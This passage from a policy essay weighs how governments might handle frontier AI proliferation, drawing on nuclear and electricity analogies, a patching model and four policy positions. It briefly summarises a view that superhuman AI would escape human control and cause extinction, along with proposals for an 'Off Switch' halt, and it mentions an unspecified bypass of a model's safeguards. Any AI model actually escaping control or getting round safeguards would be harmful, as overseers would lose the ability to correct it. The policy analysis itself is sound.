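The access scheme was slower because officials had to design it with the companies. The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to do so. Under the scheme, a developer may let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before sending it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The White House had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it over worries about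 American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but it did not publish the text or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret in mid-October. Around the start of November the administration declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this control was working before day 143.

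The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems a fair description of the pressure on companies, since any developer that saw Anthropic lose two models overnight has good reason to volunteer.

The accord of 29 September is a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December, 65 days after signing. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

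Even if the companies meet every date, the accord will do little about proliferation. The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls guard against a company's own model misbehaving, but they do not stop a rival from building a similar one, and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models did not sign the accord.

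International measures are further behind. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

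Guterres spoke 230 days after the Mythos announcement, sooner than Baruch, who spoke 333 days after the first atomic test. But only 22 per cent of the American monopoly had passed when Baruch spoke, while Guterres spoke about three months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, since hacking is only one capability. A framework that arrives in late 2027 could still matter for later capabilities, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered after five or six states had the bomb. A year would also be fast for binding rules. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal, in April 2021, to entry into force.

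*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI agreements will be harder to reach than past arms control because civilian and military uses of AI are difficult to separate, outsiders can't easily verify what a developer is doing, and entering the field costs less than building a nuclear bomb. Its main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But armies at war are a poor guide to what governments will accept in peacetime. The difficulties are real, but biology shares most of them, and states still agreed on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. They did so by leaving out inspections, which let the Soviet Union break the convention for years without being caught.

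## What do the past cases justify doing about frontier AI?

Most controls on past weapons took effect after a second state had the weapon, and some were useful anyway. Whether such late controls would also be useful for frontier AI depends on which past technology it resembles. Writers on AI policy usually compare it to the atomic bomb or electricity. The comparison to the bomb suggests controlling a scarce material, while the comparison to electricity suggests that nobody can hold the technology back and that the advantage goes to whoever learns to use it best.

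### Is AI like the bomb?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They broadly agree that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also agree that AI differs because it is software, private companies lead its development, and no event has alarmed governments about it as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also a lesson. That is fair, but by that standard the comparison would almost always count as useful. A stricter test is whether AI has a bottleneck as hard to get past as fissile material.

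Advanced chips are the best candidate for control, because few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need licences and would report resales, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips would also estimate their own location from signal delays and could disable themselves in the wrong country. To show how much chips matter, the paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and its test scores.

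The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and the correlation doesn't show that the amount of computing needed stays the same. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price, so the cost had halved about every seven months. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 used.

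The amount of uranium in a bomb has not shrunk like that. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner asks readers to imagine that it had. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Each bomb also uses up its own uranium or plutonium, while a trained model can be copied without the chips that trained it. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues, who compared chips with uranium in detail, accept that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Chips therefore limit who can train a leading model and how many copies can run at once, but not who can own a copy of an open-weight model.

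Secrecy protected the first atomic bomb less than its builders hoped. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British projects roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Producing plutonium delayed the Soviet Union for longer than that. If getting chips delayed AI developers in the same way, open-weight models should lag by much longer than ideas take to leak, but their usual lag is three to eight months, which is within Ord's range. Chip controls may still add some months, since nobody knows how short the lag would be without them.

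### Is AI like electricity?

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and finds uses in most kinds of work. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied electricity's effect on armies and navies up to the First World War. The gains came from searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of ships' guns, not from the electric rays of destruction that writers in the 1890s had predicted. Even the leading militaries did not adopt the main innovations widely until just before the war, although the dynamo dated from 1866.

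Ding and Dafoe argue that a military can exploit a general-purpose technology like electricity only if it can draw on a strong civilian industry. They test this on Russia, whose army went to war in 1914 with hardly any signalling equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg, the Germans read its orders and captured 100,000 men. Yet Russia's best submarines matched foreign ones, because a submarine fleet needs only a small group of specialists. An electrified army needs electricians everywhere, and Russia had few. They conclude that AI may strengthen the countries that already lead. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear.

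Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, started from the same comparison and reasoned that if companies drive AI development and armies can use much the same software, AI should spread quickly and the first mover should gain little. He thought the leaders might keep their advantage if computing became too expensive for everyone else, or if the most useful military systems came from purely military research.

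The short AI lags support Horowitz's faster outcome on who can get a model. Ding and Dafoe may still be right about who can use one well, since many states that bought armed drones could not run a drone campaign. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), reports that the national security experts interviewed for it often called adoption the decisive factor. But the paper also gives a reason to doubt the 2050s date. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, navies in 2040 would face a century's worth of advances, and submarines now on order might no longer be able to hide.

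The comparison with electricity helps in judging the balance of power between states, where military transformation is slow, but is a poor guide to crime and terrorism. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can do harm without the slow work of reorganising an institution.

### Deny it to terrorists and deter rival states

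Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to be in a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, they propose tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. This second plan works only if the technology stays in few hands indefinitely.

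Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A new virus can spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine, and the software in a power grid may go unpatched for years. If defenders can't catch up, a few extra months help them little. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated software such as Chrome, and GLM-5.3's failure to break Chrome is consistent with that.

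Fissile material is the historical case that supports trying to keep dangerous AI from armed groups. No armed group has acquired a nuclear weapon in 81 years, although ten states have built one. Chemical weapons are less encouraging. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve gas, with limited expertise and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that attack to argue that a similar group with AI's help could do far more harm.

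The limited spread of nuclear weapons has depended on a material that stays scarce, while a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Controls meant to keep a fixed level of capability from terrorists would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips every year.

The plan for great powers has a different weakness. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that it needs security tight enough to keep terrorists out but loose enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. Sabotage gained little time against Iran's enrichment programme and may have sped it up. A big data centre is easier to find and harder to replace than a hall of centrifuges, but an attack on one in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers.

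### Use the delay to build defences

Toner accepts that terrorists and criminals will try to use AI for catastrophic attacks, and that a single success could be terrible. She rejects trying to restrict access indefinitely because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments should treat that interval as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which to prepare. They could help the operators of power and water systems get ready, put the best AI into defensive software first, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

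She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models closed for a time, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts before anyone has it. Forecasting has the advantage of not requiring rivals to cooperate.

The best historical support for giving defenders a head start is the cipher DES, which IBM strengthened against an attack long before outsiders discovered it. But IBM had only one design to strengthen, while a flaw in Windows stays open on each computer until the patch is installed there, as the WannaCry attack showed.

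How much a longer buffer is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company that gives selected defenders a new model before releasing it to the public. The head start helps a defender only if its protection is in place before a capable adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. In the model, defenders finish at a rate $\mu$, the adversary finds a substitute at a rate $\lambda$, and the release comes after time $\tau$. The chance that a defender is ready in time is then

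$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Commey's illustrative value for $\lambda$ is 0.95 a year, so the adversary needs just over a year on average. The 87-day median patching time from Moody's implies a $\mu$ of about 2.9 a year. The buffer after the Mythos announcement lasted 143 days.

| Case | Patch available on the first day | Patch takes eight weeks to appear |
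|---|---|---|
| 143-day buffer, median patching time of 87 days | 59% | 39% |
| One-year buffer, same patching time | 74% | 63% |
| 143-day buffer, patching time halved | 80% | 59% |

Halving the patching time helps about as much as making the buffer two and a half times longer. The percentages depend on a guess about the adversary, so only the comparison between rows is very informative. That comparison suggests that a government with no power over foreign developers could do nearly as much good by speeding up repairs at home.

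Commey also shows how holding back a model can hinder defenders more than an attacker. This happens if the attacker finds a substitute sooner. A state agency, for example, may be able to steal or distil the model, while the volunteers who maintain free software usually can't. Open release isn't necessarily better, though, because casual criminals, who have no other way to get the capability, may gain the most from it.

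Toner acknowledges the main objection to her plan, which is that AI may move so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. In that case, she doesn't like the world's chances. Evidence that progress sped up in 2026 makes this objection stronger than it was when she wrote in 2025.

### Build resilience and limit emergency powers

Kapoor and Narayanan assume a shorter window still. They think the gap between the best models and publicly available ones is at most a few months, so the urgent task is to make society better at withstanding attacks from any source. Their disagreement with Toner is mostly about how readily governments should restrict AI companies. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it

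- restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm,
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses the normal process of making law.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it.

The American export order of June 2026 has at least two of them. It responded to a feared misuse, and it affected Anthropic and its customers. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the order came after Amazon warned the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The third is arguable, because the administration acted alone but used an existing export law. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability at all, or only decides who can use it easily.

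Kapoor and Narayanan consider encryption the best precedent. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated bug-finding tools have long outperformed unaided humans and have been free to download. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

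Resilience can also cover more than software. Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by where they interrupt an attack. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. Whichever model the criminal used, the company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less.

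Biology is the hardest case for this view, because a society can't patch people as it patches software. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and learn practical skills, so governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials. This is a good argument because it relies on controlling physical supplies, as governments do with uranium, rather than the model, which anyone can copy. But AI may also teach attackers some of the practical skills.

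Their explanation of why governments have neglected resilience is a serious objection to relying on it. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all of this. An emergency order, by contrast, needs only the president. If they are right about the government, resilience measures may not be in place before the next open-weight model is released.

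Two proposals try to tie the release of models to this preparation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would allow more openness for models that pass stricter safety assessments. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model could be acceptable to release in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. That is sensible for a single country, but published weights reach every country at once, so the least prepared country would bear the risk of a decision made elsewhere.

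### Halt frontier development

Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no delay before others catch up would be long enough. They expect that AI systems far more capable than humans would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. If so, the danger starts when the first developer has such a system, however long others take to follow.

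They want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development everywhere. An international halt would follow, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that continuing was safe. They argue that even people who doubt the extinction risk should want the ability to stop. In their own judgement, the halt carries a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, while today's light regulation carries a high risk of loss of control and misuse. They list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks.

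Past cases give little reason to expect a voluntary version to work. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret. Enrico Fermi held back some results in America, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published in March and April, which was enough to end the restraint. By the end of April, Ord reports, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly object to a pause on AI because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and without a way to verify compliance each side would assume that the other was cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that such suspicions can be right.

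The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent than the Baruch Plan, which would have locked in an American lead. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. American and Chinese AI developers are months apart, so a halt today would lock in a much smaller lead. A short lead might therefore make a treaty easier to agree on, although it also leaves less time to negotiate one. Hatz reports that some researchers consider counting chips a manageable way for inspectors to verify an agreement, but it would work less well as training needs fewer chips.

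### What would count against each position

| Position | Window it assumes | Observation that would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Indefinite for terrorists | Open-weight models keep gaining dangerous skills within months under strict chip controls | It took 143 days for writing exploits, but no government has tried controls as strict as they propose |
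| Toner | Months to a couple of years | Defenders get repeated warnings and still leave most systems exposed, or controls keep a capability scarce for many years | Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, and few appear in Anthropic's ledger as fixed |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | A few months at most | Serious harm within weeks of an open release that better preparation could not have prevented, or a lag that widens to years under chip controls | Neither has happened |
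| Barnett and Scher | No length is enough | Developers keep far more capable systems under control, or a state evades an inspected halt unnoticed | No test yet, since neither such systems nor such a halt exists |

A widening lag would not necessarily mean that American export controls were working, because a leader whose own models speed up its research could pull away even from followers with plenty of chips. If followers under the controls fell behind and followers with free access to chips did not, the controls would probably be the reason, and the case for denial would be much stronger. So far the best open-weight models have come from China, the country the controls target.

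If no disaster follows the release of GLM-5.3, that would also be weak evidence about biological risk. The release tested hacking, where defenders can repair the target, and a society that copes with a month of attacks on websites might not cope with a new pathogen. For hacking, the past cases support short delays in release, provided that defenders use the time to make repairs. For biological weapons, they support strict control of materials and laboratory services now, before any model makes the knowledge easy to use, because controls on the physical steps can still work after a model's weights are public.
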